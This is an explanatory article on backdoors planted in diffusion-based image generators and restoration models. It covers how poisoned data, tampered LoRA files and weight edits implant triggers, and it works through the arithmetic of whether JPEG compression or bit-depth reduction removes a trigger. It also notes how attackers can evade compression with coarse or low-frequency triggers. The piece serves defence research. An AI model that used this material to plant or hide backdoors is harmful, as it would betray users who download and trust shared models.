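# Defences against backdoors in image-generation models: input compression and activation-based pruning

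## Backdoors in image generators and how defences are scored

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise the model works normally. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix, a public model that edits photographs according to written instructions, by retraining it on a mixture of clean and doctored examples. The retrained editor still follows instructions on ordinary photographs, such as turning a church into a mosque. When a photograph carries the trigger, an invisible watermark, the editor ignores the instruction and returns one fixed picture. It did so for 95.6% of the watermarked test photographs and none of the clean ones.

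That fixed picture is the backdoor target, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Two possible defences take little computation. One compresses the incoming photograph, as JPEG does, to try to remove the trigger along with other fine detail. The other removes the neurons that carry the backdoor, assuming that their activations can identify them.

### The models

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing noise in many steps. Training starts from the opposite end. The training software takes a real image x₀, picks a step t, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

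x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. A neural network receives x_t and t and predicts ε, and the training loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts, often for about 50 steps, or 1,000 in older designs.

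Denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion, the most widely shared open family: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, an image encoder and decoder that translate between pixels and latents, and a denoising network that works on the latents. The text steers the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. For years this network was a U-Net, a convolutional design, but many newer models use a transformer. A pruning rule written for the channels of a U-Net does not carry over to transformers unchanged. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes flow matching, a close relative of diffusion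 in which the network learns a deterministic path from noise to image.

An image-to-image model takes a picture as part of its input. Examples include editors, denoisers, upscalers and inpainting models, which fill in a missing region. In a latent editor such as InstructPix2Pix, an image encoder converts the user's photograph into a latent, which the denoising network receives at every step alongside the instruction. A trigger hidden in the photograph therefore has to change the latent to affect the denoising network. ControlNet, an add-on that steers Stable Diffusion with a picture such as an edge map or a pose, takes image input in a similar way.

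### How a backdoor gets in

One way to implant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, assumed an attacker who supplies a few of the training examples but does not control the training itself. Each poisoned example pairs a control image containing the trigger with the image the attacker wants, and ordinary training on these examples implants the backdoor. They tested this on ControlNets for two versions of Stable Diffusion, using 1,000 training images of celebrity faces and 1,000 of everyday objects. Poisoning 1% of the images, about ten, gave an attack success rate (ASR, the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor target) of between 64% and 98%. ASR did not rise steadily with the share of poisoned images. For faces on Stable Diffusion 2 it was 98% at 1% poisoning, 74% at 5% and 92% at 10%, which suggests that results can vary considerably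 between training runs.

The other route is to publish a tampered model for users to download. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022), the first study of backdoors planted in the diffusion process itself, describes a user who takes a model from a public repository and accepts it if its measured image quality matches what the publisher advertised. The attacker controls the training data and procedure, and can start from a clean public model. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough to plant the backdoor in most of the settings tested.

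Later attacks need far fewer resources. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts a backdoor into a LoRA, a small file of weight adjustments that users load on top of a base model. The LoRA had 28 million parameters, compared with 860 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and reached an ASR of 99.8% without changing the base model. Simply training a LoRA on poisoned data reached 5.4%. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences on diffusion models, reports that one method took under 20 seconds by editing a few weights directly, with no training data.

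All of this is laboratory work, but people do download strangers' model files on a large scale. The diffusers library, the usual tool for loading image models, is downloaded about seven million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads, a count the attackers had probably inflated. That attack used ordinary malware in a loading script, which a scan for hostile code might catch. Backdoored weights are only numbers, with no hostile code for such a scan to find, and they load normally.

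Someone who has downloaded a model has its weights and can usually gather some clean images, but has no example of the trigger and usually doesn't know the target. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the service provider won't show the weights to an outside auditor. The auditor therefore can't prune the model, but can still compress its inputs if they control what goes into it.

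### Where the trigger sits

Chou and colleagues put their trigger in the starting noise. The software normally draws this noise from a Gaussian centred on zero; *PureDiffusion* (2024) describes the triggered noise as drawn from a Gaussian centred on the trigger pattern. In a model that generates faces, an eyeglasses-shaped trigger made every output the same picture of a cat. The attacker needs some way to influence the noise, and has none if the user draws it privately.

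An attacker needs less access to use a text trigger, since people paste prompts from anywhere. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, mentions an emoji or a non-Latin character as the trigger. *BlackMirror* (2026) gives the example "a phôto of a dog", in which the accented letter is the trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) includes an invisible character and a complete, innocent-looking sentence among the triggers it tests, and Lyu and colleagues used an everyday adjective in front of an everyday noun. *PEPPER* (2025) rewords the prompt before the model receives it, which is the textual counterpart of image compression.

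Compression might remove a trigger only if the trigger is in the input image. Besides the watermarked photographs, examples include the inpainting models in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), which return a picture of a hat whenever the masked photograph contains an invisible trigger, whatever the text prompt. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) extends the attack to denoising and upscaling networks. JPEG compression leaves some image triggers largely intact. Lapid and Dubin used a logo covering a tenth of the picture, and *BadBlocks* (2025) cites an attack triggered by the artistic style of the input.

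| Where the trigger sits | Input compression | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | No effect: the trigger is not in an input picture | Possible in principle, in the denoising network |
| Text prompt | No effect | Possible in principle, in the text encoder or the denoising network |
| Input image | Possible if the trigger depends on fine detail | Possible in principle, in whichever network reacts to the picture |

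Some attacks combine trigger types. *TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor for image editors that activates only when a text trigger and a visual trigger appear together, so a defence that disrupts either trigger should be enough to block it.

Pruning applies to every backdoor in the table because they all reside in the model's weights, whatever input triggers them. The best-known form, fine-pruning, removes the neurons least active on clean data and then retrains the model briefly on clean data. However, a backdoor can be in any part of a model that has several. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) reports backdoors in the three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, made by changing under 0.2% of their parameters. Tampering with a single encoder was often enough to make the model replace one object with another. Pruning the denoising network would not remove such a backdoor.

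### Counting successful attacks

The ASR depends on what counts as producing the target, which is easy to define when the target is a fixed picture. Chen and colleagues compute the mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the target, pixel by pixel, and count a success when it falls below 0.1. Chou and colleagues report the average MSE instead of applying a threshold, so in their results a low figure means a strong attack and an effective defence raises it.

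Lin and colleagues distinguish five kinds of target: a set image, a patch stamped on the output, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. Many targets can be met by more than one image. If the attacker wants a cat wherever the user asked for a dog, countless images qualify, so pixel error can't show whether the attack worked. Researchers then use another model to judge the output. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell target images from normal edits. It recognised targets with just over 90% accuracy, so gaps of a few points between their ASR figures mean little. Lapid and Dubin, whose target was explicit imagery, counted an attack as successful only if the image scored above 0.7 on a detector of such content and had a similarity above 0.7 to a reference image. Lyu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, as the judge.

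The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate (ASR). Lin and colleagues scored the same dog-to-cat attack, EvilEdit, at 37.1% with an image classifier and at 61.1% with GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images. Comparing ASRs across papers is therefore unreliable without checking how each was judged. The drop in ASR that a defence causes, measured by one judge on one model, is a more reliable figure.

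Some papers also report the false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that yield the target. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 11.4% for the weakest of their three watermarks. A rate that high is a problem for the attacker, because ordinary users will trigger the backdoor by accident.

### Measuring what a defence costs

Clean quality is how well the model does its normal job on inputs without a trigger. For a classifier, accuracy alone measures this, as the share of test images the model labels correctly. An image generator has no single correct output for a prompt such as "a dog on a beach" or an instruction to make a street look snowy, so researchers use several measures, each covering part of what a user would care about.

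FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A pretrained image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the software summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features. The distance between real images (r) and generated ones (g) is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it doesn't measure the quality of any single image, and a model could score well even if its images don't match their prompts. The score also depends on the reference images and the sample size. Chou and colleagues compared 10,000 generated images with 50,000 training images.

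The remaining three measures compare one image with another. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the mean squared pixel error (MSE) in decibels as 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE), where M is the largest value a pixel can take. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure window by window and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the internal features that a pretrained network computes for each image. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, lower for LPIPS.

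These three measures can give conflicting rankings. Chen and colleagues used them to check how visible their watermarks were. StegaStamp scored 31.9 dB on PSNR, 0.927 on SSIM and 0.055 on LPIPS, while RoSteALS scored 28.4 dB, 0.876 and 0.031. StegaStamp therefore changes the photograph less by PSNR and SSIM, but more by LPIPS. The same measure can also be used for different purposes. It may describe how well a trigger is hidden, how much a compressed photograph differs from the original, or how far a defended model's output has moved from a reference, and only the last of these is clean quality.

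Testers can compare a denoiser's or upscaler's output with the good image from which they made the noisy or shrunken input. Most editors have no such reference, so testers use CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space where closeness stands for similarity of meaning. On clean photographs, the editor that Chen and colleagues backdoored with StegaStamp matched the untampered one in how well the change in the picture followed the change in wording (0.208 against 0.207). However, its edits resembled the original photographs less (0.759 against 0.822), so the first score alone would not have shown the damage from the tampering.

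### Why a defence needs two numbers

The attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to judge a defence, because a defence can lower it and still leave the results unusable or the model damaged. A filter that replaced every image with a grey square, for example, would bring the ASR to zero. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) covers tests of six defences against a backdoor in image classifiers; one of them, CLP, suppressed the backdoor but degraded the model too much for it to be relied on. For text-to-image models, *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) argues that a backdoor can distort how the text encoder handles ordinary prompts, and that a defence aimed at the trigger may lower the ASR without repairing that damage.

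Clean quality alone is just as uninformative. In experiments by Chou and colleagues, backdoored models with less than 30% of their training data poisoned often had a better FID than the clean model they started from, so a user choosing between the two by FID would often have picked the backdoored one.

The same paper contains a defence scored properly on both counts. The defence clips the estimated image to the valid range of pixel values at each denoising step. This sharply increased the error between triggered outputs and the target, while FID stayed about the same. Chou and colleagues warned that the method might not withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, so even good scores on both measures apply only to the attacks tested.

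Lin and colleagues caution that conclusions about classifiers may not apply to diffusion models, which take more kinds of input and allow more kinds of backdoor target. A one-point loss in classifier accuracy also has no agreed equivalent in FID or LPIPS. Wang and colleagues, surveying earlier defences for diffusion models, say that pruning, weight editing and retraining can each remove part of a backdoor but significantly reduce generation quality. Compression leaves the weights unchanged but degrades every input image, whether or not it carries a trigger.

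## How JPEG compression removes a trigger

JPEG shrinks picture files by storing fine detail less precisely than broad areas of light and colour, because people notice the loss of fine detail least. Many invisible triggers are faint, fine-grained changes to the pixels, so compressing a picture before the model receives it can remove them. Whether a given trigger survives depends mostly on one rounding step and can be predicted with fairly simple arithmetic.

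### From pixels to frequencies

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values. Most encoders then halve the width and height of the two colour channels, keeping one value for each 2×2 group of pixels, because eyes are less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. This step alone destroys some triggers. Suppose a trigger changes only the colour values, raising and lowering them by the same amount in a checkerboard pattern. Every 2×2 group then holds two raised and two lowered values, so an encoder that averages each group cancels the pattern at any quality setting.

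Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value so that the range centres on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT rewrites the 64 pixel values as 64 coefficients, each measuring how much of one wave pattern the block contains. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines it in the 1992 JPEG standard as

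S(v,u) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(y,x) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and s(y,x) is the value in row y and column x. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and give the frequency, or how quickly the wave alternates across and down the block. C is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. S(0,0) is eight times the block's average value. S(7,7) measures the finest pattern, which is close to a checkerboard of single pixels.

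The DCT itself loses no information, since its inverse returns the original pixels. It helps compression by separating the image content by frequency. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so most of the signal is in the low-frequency coefficients, and many of the high-frequency ones are close to zero.

### Rounding and the quality factor

JPEG loses most of its information in the next step, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a whole number, the quantisation step Q(v,u), and rounds the result to the nearest integer:

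Sq(v,u) = round( S(v,u) / Q(v,u) )

The file stores these integers losslessly. To decode it, the software multiplies each integer by the step used in encoding, applies the inverse DCT, adds 128 and clips the values to the valid range. A coefficient smaller in magnitude than half its step becomes zero, and the decoder cannot restore it. Any other coefficient comes back as the nearest multiple of its step.

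The steps come from a table of 64 numbers. The standard's example table for brightness has 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest, so the encoder records the finest pattern about six times more coarsely than the average brightness. Most users never see this table. They choose a quality factor q from 1 to 100, and the software scales the table to match. The usual rule appears in libjpeg-turbo's *jcparam.c*, a source file from a widely used JPEG library. For a table entry T it computes

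scale = 5000 / q if q is below 50, and 200 − 2q otherwise

Q = (T · scale + 50) / 100, dropping any fraction and keeping the result between 1 and 255

At quality 50 the scale is 100 and the table applies unchanged. At 75, the library's default, the scale is 50 and the steps are about half as large. At 100 every step is 1, and quantisation changes very little. Programs that use their own tables can produce a different picture at the same quality factor, so a setting that removes a trigger in one program may not remove it in another.

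### A worked example

A checkerboard trigger adds b to the brightness of every other pixel and subtracts b from the rest. Its DCT coefficient S(7,7) is about 6.6b. At quality 50 the step for this coefficient is 99, so in a block where the clean coefficient is near zero, rounding sets S(7,7) to zero whenever 6.6b is less than 49.5, or b is below about 7.5. The other coefficients hold roughly a third of the pattern's energy, but as b increases, none of them reaches half its own step before S(7,7) does. A checkerboard of ±7 on a plain background therefore disappears entirely.

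A trigger that brightens every pixel by 2 changes only S(0,0), by 8 × 2 = 16, which is exactly one step at quality 50. The rounded integer goes up by one whatever the clean coefficient was, and the decoder returns a block that is brighter by 2. The trigger survives intact, although it changes each pixel by less than a third as much as the checkerboard did.

At quality 75 the quantisation step is 50 for the checkerboard and 8 for the brightness shift. Rounding deletes the checkerboard only if b is below about 3.8, so a checkerboard of ±5, which vanished at quality 50, survives. A brightness shift of 2 moves its coefficient by two steps, and a shift of 1 moves it by one. The same calculation gives the following thresholds at other settings.

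| Quality factor | Step at highest frequency | Checkerboard vanishes for b below about | Step at lowest frequency | Brightness shift equal to one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 198 | 15 | 32 | 4 |
| 50 | 99 | 7.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 75 | 50 | 3.8 | 8 | 1 |
| 85 | 30 | 2.3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 95 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 |

Pixel values are whole numbers, so at quality 95 even the faintest possible checkerboard, ±1, survives.

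Few triggers are pure checkerboards or uniform shifts, but the strength a trigger needs to survive changes quickly between these extremes. If a trigger lightens the left half of each block by b and darkens the right half by b, its main coefficient is about 7.2b. The quantisation step for that coefficient at quality 50 is only 11, so a change of ±1 survives on a plain background. A pattern four pixels wide needs about a tenth of the strength of a pattern one pixel wide.

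Removal also depends on the clean coefficient being near zero. Suppose a patch of grass has a value of 40 in S(7,7), which alone rounds to zero at quality 50. A checkerboard of ±3 adds about 20, and the total of 60 rounds to one step, which the decoder turns into 99. Rounding has made the faint trigger much stronger in that block, while deleting it from the smooth sky above. Compression therefore alters a trigger unevenly across a textured photograph, and whether the remaining parts activate the backdoor depends on what the model learned.

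### What compression removes along with the trigger

By this arithmetic, compression should remove faint, fine-grained triggers and spare coarse or strong ones. Results from tests on image classifiers mostly match this prediction. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, planted ordinary backdoors in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and compressed the triggered test images in three formats. They used quality 50 for JPEG and WebP, and a setting on a different scale for JPEG2000. The triggers were random noise, the word "TEST" as a visible logo, and a patch that the attacker computes to strongly activate chosen neurons.

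| Trigger (CIFAR-10 classifier) | ASR without compression | JPEG | JPEG2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| "TEST" logo | 99.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Computed patch | 100% | 54.7% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

On a second classifier, trained on 224×224-pixel photographs of faces, the computed patch still had an ASR of 96.6% after JPEG compression. Picture size probably explains much of the difference. A CIFAR-10 picture contains only 16 blocks, so a small patch may cover just one or two of them. The same patch scaled up to a larger photograph spans many blocks and counts as coarse detail. Image editors usually work on even larger pictures, which helps the attacker if the trigger grows with the picture.

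Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, give more direct evidence that fine detail carries the trigger. When they filtered the high frequencies out of triggered test images without compressing them, the ASR of several invisible attacks on classifiers fell sharply. They also recompressed images carrying FTrojan, a faint trigger that spreads small changes across the picture, and tested them on a traffic-sign classifier. The ASR rose with the quality factor, as the rounding rule implies, from 10.8% at quality 50 to 17.9% at 75, but was still only 25.6% at 90.

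JPEG removes faint, fine detail whether it belongs to a trigger or to the texture of hair, cloth or grass. If quality 50 removes a checkerboard of ±7, it also removes real detail of the same strength and fineness. This loss usually has little effect on a classifier, because the label depends mainly on shapes and colours, but it harms an upscaler or a restorer, which relies on faint traces in the input to reconstruct fine detail. An upscaler that enlarges a picture four times in each dimension also turns each 8×8 block into 32×32 pixels, so damage within a block covers a much larger area of the output.

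Compression also adds artifacts. The encoder rounds each block separately, so the edges of neighbouring blocks no longer match, and a faint grid appears at low quality. Ripples appear beside sharp outlines. A model that sharpens its input may sharpen these artifacts too. Compression is also a problem for denoisers because it changes the noise in their input, and a typical denoiser learns to remove only a particular kind of random noise. How much quality a working generator loses has to be measured on such models.

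### Other formats and filters

JPEG2000 avoids the grid by using a wavelet transform, which splits the whole picture into a coarse version and successive layers of finer detail. It then stores the finer layers less precisely. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel, 2018) compared it with JPEG on a classifier. The test images were adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered slightly so that an untampered classifier gets them wrong, and they carried no backdoor trigger. When both formats were set to lose the same amount of information, as measured by PSNR, JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in 9 of 16 comparisons and JPEG in 6, with one tie.

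JPEG2000 did better than JPEG at the strongest compression each format allowed. Against the faintest attack, accuracy was 63% with JPEG2000, 48% with JPEG and 22% without compression. But the JPEG2000 files were also smaller, at about 5 KB against 9 to 11.5 KB, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of stronger compression.

WebP, in its usual lossy form, predicts each block from neighbouring pixels it has already coded, then transforms and rounds the difference between the prediction and the real block. In the table above, it performs much like the other two formats against noise and logos. The gap is larger for the computed patch, but this is weak evidence about which format is better because their quality scales do not correspond.

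The type of trigger seems to matter more than the format. Li and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 classifiers with two conventional formats, JPEG2000 and BPG, and three formats based on neural networks. Across the five formats, the ASR of FTrojan stayed between 12% and 13%. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, stayed between 44% and 48%, and WaNet, which bends the picture slightly, between 75% and 78%. They also compressed the training images, so the figures partly reflect how well the classifiers learned the backdoor. Even so, replacing JPEG with a newer format probably would not stop a trigger like WaNet.

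Unlike JPEG, bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value separately. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) used 3 bits per colour channel, which leaves eight levels about 36 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of 2 affects only pixels close to the border between two levels, or around one pixel in 18 if the values are evenly spread. Bit-depth reduction can therefore remove a faint uniform shift that JPEG would preserve, and it treats coarse and fine triggers alike. It also causes visible banding in skies and skin, since only 512 colours remain. It might backfire against a trigger such as BppAttack's, because clean pictures with few colour levels could resemble triggered ones.

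JPEG deletes small coefficients and leaves large ones nearly unchanged, so it can remove a faint trigger and keep a sharp outline. A Gaussian blur weakens all detail of a given fineness by the same factor, however strong it is, so it softens real edges of the same fineness as much as it weakens the trigger.

PhotoGuard adds invisible noise to a photograph so that a diffusion model cannot edit it convincingly. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) found that JPEG compression removed this protection on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a case where compression helped the attacker. Edits became stable somewhere between quality 95 and 85 for noise aimed at the image encoder, and between 85 and 75 for noise aimed at the whole diffusion process. Gaussian blur, rotation and flipping did not remove the protection, and median blur showed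 at most a hint of success at its strongest setting.

This evidence comes from a real image editor, but the noise was an adversarial perturbation, the model had no backdoor, and the researchers judged a few example pictures by eye. Gaussian blur should have weakened the protective noise if it consisted mainly of high frequencies, so the loss of fine detail is probably not the full explanation. However, the blur also destroyed much of the picture's content, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say makes the cause hard to determine.

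### Where the idea came from

The defence began as a response to adversarial examples. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, applied JPEG at quality 75 to pictures altered to fool an image classifier. On clean pictures, the classifier gave its preferred label an average probability of about 0.6. Changing each pixel value by 1 out of 255 cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. Compression made almost no difference against changes of 5 or 10 out of 255. These results are at least consistent with the worked example's threshold of 3.8 for a checkerboard at this quality, although the adversarial changes spread over many frequencies.

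They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would help. They shuffled the changes JPEG had made to each picture into random positions and added them to the altered picture. The classifier did no better, and its average confidence in the right label fell further. So the benefit depends on which changes JPEG makes, not just their size.

Dziugaite and colleagues hypothesised that compression helps because classifiers learn from JPEG images. They suggested that a perturbation moves a picture outside the set of possible JPEG images, where the classifier behaves unpredictably, and that compression moves it back. This explanation transfers poorly to backdoors, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to triggered pictures in a particular way. The rounding explanation does transfer, since it concerns only whether the trigger is still in the picture.

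Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, developed the idea into a general preprocessing step and tested it at different quality factors on two small classifiers. More compression helped at first, but past a certain point attacks succeeded more often again, probably because the damage from JPEG confused the classifier. Against DeepFool, an attack designed to change the image as little as possible, the steepest gain came at quality 100, where quantisation does almost nothing. Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool mainly alters the colour channels, which JPEG shrinks at every setting. Retraining the classifiers on compressed pictures made them more accurate on such pictures. The same could help an image editor cope with compressed input, but retraining a large generator is expensive, unlike compression alone.

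Das and colleagues point out a practical advantage, which is that the user needs no knowledge of the model or the attack. The defence does assume something about what the attacker knows. When Guo and colleagues tested input transformations, the attacker in their main tests had the classifier's full design and weights but didn't know about the defence. They hoped that transformations such as rounding would also be hard for an informed attacker to defeat, because they give no useful gradient to follow. Their strongest defences were two other methods that add randomness. One rebuilds the picture from a random sample of its pixels, and the other rebuilds it from patches of clean photographs. Neither would suit an editor that has to preserve the user's own photograph.

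The user has an advantage against backdoors because the attacker has to fix the model's response to the trigger during training, before the user chooses a format or quality factor. An adversarial attacker, by contrast, can study the defence before altering a picture. However, JPEG is the obvious choice, and a backdoor attacker who expects it can use a low-frequency trigger or train the model on compressed triggered pictures.

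The user also has to choose a quality factor without seeing a trigger. They can measure how much each setting reduces clean quality, but not how far it lowers the ASR, so the natural choice is the strongest compression that keeps clean quality acceptable. A mild setting may have no effect. If a triggered photograph has already been saved as a JPEG at quality 75 and the trigger still works, compressing it again at 75 on the same block grid leaves its coefficients almost unchanged, because they are already multiples of the quantisation steps.

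## Tests of compression on image-to-image models

The best results for compression come from tests of faint triggers on image classifiers. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who publishes a poisoned set of training images, which then go through ordinary lossy compression before anyone trains a model on them. The three attacks below have a high ASR when nobody compresses the images. With JPEG compression, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to these levels:

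| Classifier design | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 73.3% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 50.8% |
| SENet | 11.4% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 11.3% | 13.0% | 17.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a classifier with no backdoor would show an attack success rate of about 10% if the test included pictures that already belonged to the target class. FTrojan had probably stopped working on all four network designs. The results for WaNet vary far more, so the effect of compression can depend on the network as well as the trigger.

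Compression also weakened SAA and Narcissus, two attacks that are harder to spot because their poisoned images keep the correct labels. After compression with a format based on a neural network, the attack success rate on a traffic-sign classifier was 10.0% for SAA and 17.3% for Narcissus.

Their recompression test on traffic signs is closer to what the user of a finished model could do. Before recompression, FTrojan had an ASR of 89.3% because a special encoding had kept its trigger intact. Saving the test images again as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered the ASR by about 71 points and reduced clean accuracy from 97.4% to 93.1%.

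The most encouraging result on an image generator comes from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who used JPEG compression to remove PhotoGuard's protective noise. One version of this noise makes the image encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 encode a photograph as if it were plain grey, so an edit loses the original subject. In their example, the prompt described a dog in heavy rain on muddy ground. With the protected photograph, the dog's front paw blended into something like foam. After compression at quality 65, the edit resembled one made from the unprotected photograph, and the rain was more prominent. Compression also restored realistic backgrounds and clothing when the noise targeted the whole diffusion process.

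This success may not carry over to backdoors. PhotoGuard acts on an untampered model, whereas a backdoored model has learned to respond to its trigger and might still respond to a damaged copy.

### Denoisers and upscalers

*I2I Backdoor* contains the most direct test of compression on image-restoration models. It attacks five networks, DPIR, SCUNet, MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN, none of them a diffusion model. Each is trained either to denoise photographs or to enlarge them. The attacker trains the network and offers it for download, so a user who relies on compression has to compress the input pictures.

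The trigger is a single noise pattern that the attacker adds to a picture, changing no pixel value by more than 15 out of 255. The researchers computed it so that it already pushed a network's output towards the target, an unrelated picture of a bug. They also tried patches, colour shifts, photo filters and blended images. Most of these triggers worked on the denoisers but reduced output quality on clean pictures. Only the computed pattern performed well on all five upscalers.

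The researchers measured the attack's success by the SSIM between the output and the bug picture, instead of by ASR. Without compression, the five denoisers scored between 0.9986 and 0.9995 on triggered pictures, so they reproduced the bug almost perfectly. On clean pictures, the SSIM between the output and the noise-free original was 0.875 to 0.915, compared with 0.884 to 0.917 for untampered networks.

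Compressing the inputs consistently reduced clean quality by more than it reduced the attack score. The researchers concluded that compression is far from an effective defence against this attack. They present the results as curves and give no numbers in the text, so the size of either loss at a given setting is unclear.

The trigger's strength probably explains much of this result. Even a single-pixel checkerboard of ±15, the kind of pattern that JPEG removes most easily, survives on a plain background until the quality falls to about 25. A computed noise pattern probably also has coarser parts, which would survive even stronger compression.

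The two scores also measure tasks of different difficulty. Restoring a clean photograph requires the faint detail that JPEG discards, so any loss in the input lowers the score. To produce the bug, the network only has to detect the trigger, because the target is always the same. The attack score can therefore stay near 1 until the trigger is no longer detectable. It would then probably fall steeply, but by then the restored photographs may be too poor to use.

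Reducing the bit depth of the inputs did not help either, and the attack score stayed high as the number of bits fell. This result is again given only as curves, without numbers. The high score is unsurprising, because a change of 15 moves roughly two pixels in five to a neighbouring level with 3 bits per colour channel, and almost nine in ten with 4 bits, and rounding enlarges the trigger wherever it survives.

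The researchers found that laying clean pictures over a triggered one, as part of a method for detecting triggers, destroyed the trigger. This is no use for cleaning inputs, because it would ruin the user's own picture as well. Brief retraining on clean images also left the backdoor in place.

Object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a photograph, show a similar trade-off. *BadDet+* (2026) reports JPEG tests at several quality factors on two detectors, FCOS and DINO. Against an attack that makes them mislabel objects, quality 25 worked best, but the ASR was still above 60% in every case. Compression weakened the backdoor mainly at settings that already harmed the detectors' normal performance. Detectors, like denoisers, may need finer detail than classifiers do.

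### Compressing the training images

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacks five upscalers that enlarge a picture fourfold in each dimension. The attacker only publishes poisoned training data and has no control over the training. Earlier attacks on upscalers paired a triggered input with an obviously wrong output, which anyone cleaning the data might notice. *BadSR* pairs the triggered input with a copy of the correct output, slightly altered so that it resembles the attacker's target in the internal features of a neural network.

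A backdoored upscaler then produces pictures with features of the target image rather than the complete image. To calculate the ASR, the researchers trained a classifier that recognised these outputs with 92.4% accuracy. Without compression, the ASR was between 80.9% and 90.1% across the five upscalers and three sets of test pictures.

The researchers then applied JPEG at various quality factors to all the low-resolution images in the poisoned training set and trained the upscalers on the result. As quality decreased, the ASR fell gradually on most of the upscalers and sharply on ESRGAN. They argue that the attack is robust in practice, since people defending an upscaler usually avoid very low-quality images to preserve output quality. The paper plots these results only as curves, and its discussion gives no figures for clean quality.

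They do not explain the sharp fall on ESRGAN. This may be because they computed the trigger with the help of RRDBNet, the network at the core of ESRGAN. The attack on ESRGAN may have relied on fine detail suited to that network, which JPEG then removed. This is a guess, and testing it would require a trigger computed on another network.

Bit-depth reduction of the same training images left an ASR of at least 70% on every upscaler, down from the original 81–90%. This decrease is far too small to rely on.

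Guo and colleagues introduce compression as a defence applied to a model's inputs, but they test a different defence, compressing its training data. Compressing the inputs of a finished model does not remove the backdoor, because the model has already learned to respond to the intact trigger. Input compression works only if it changes the trigger so much that the model no longer responds to it. The user has to compress every picture, and this may degrade every output. Compressing inputs is the only form of compression available to someone who has downloaded a backdoored model and does not plan to retrain it.

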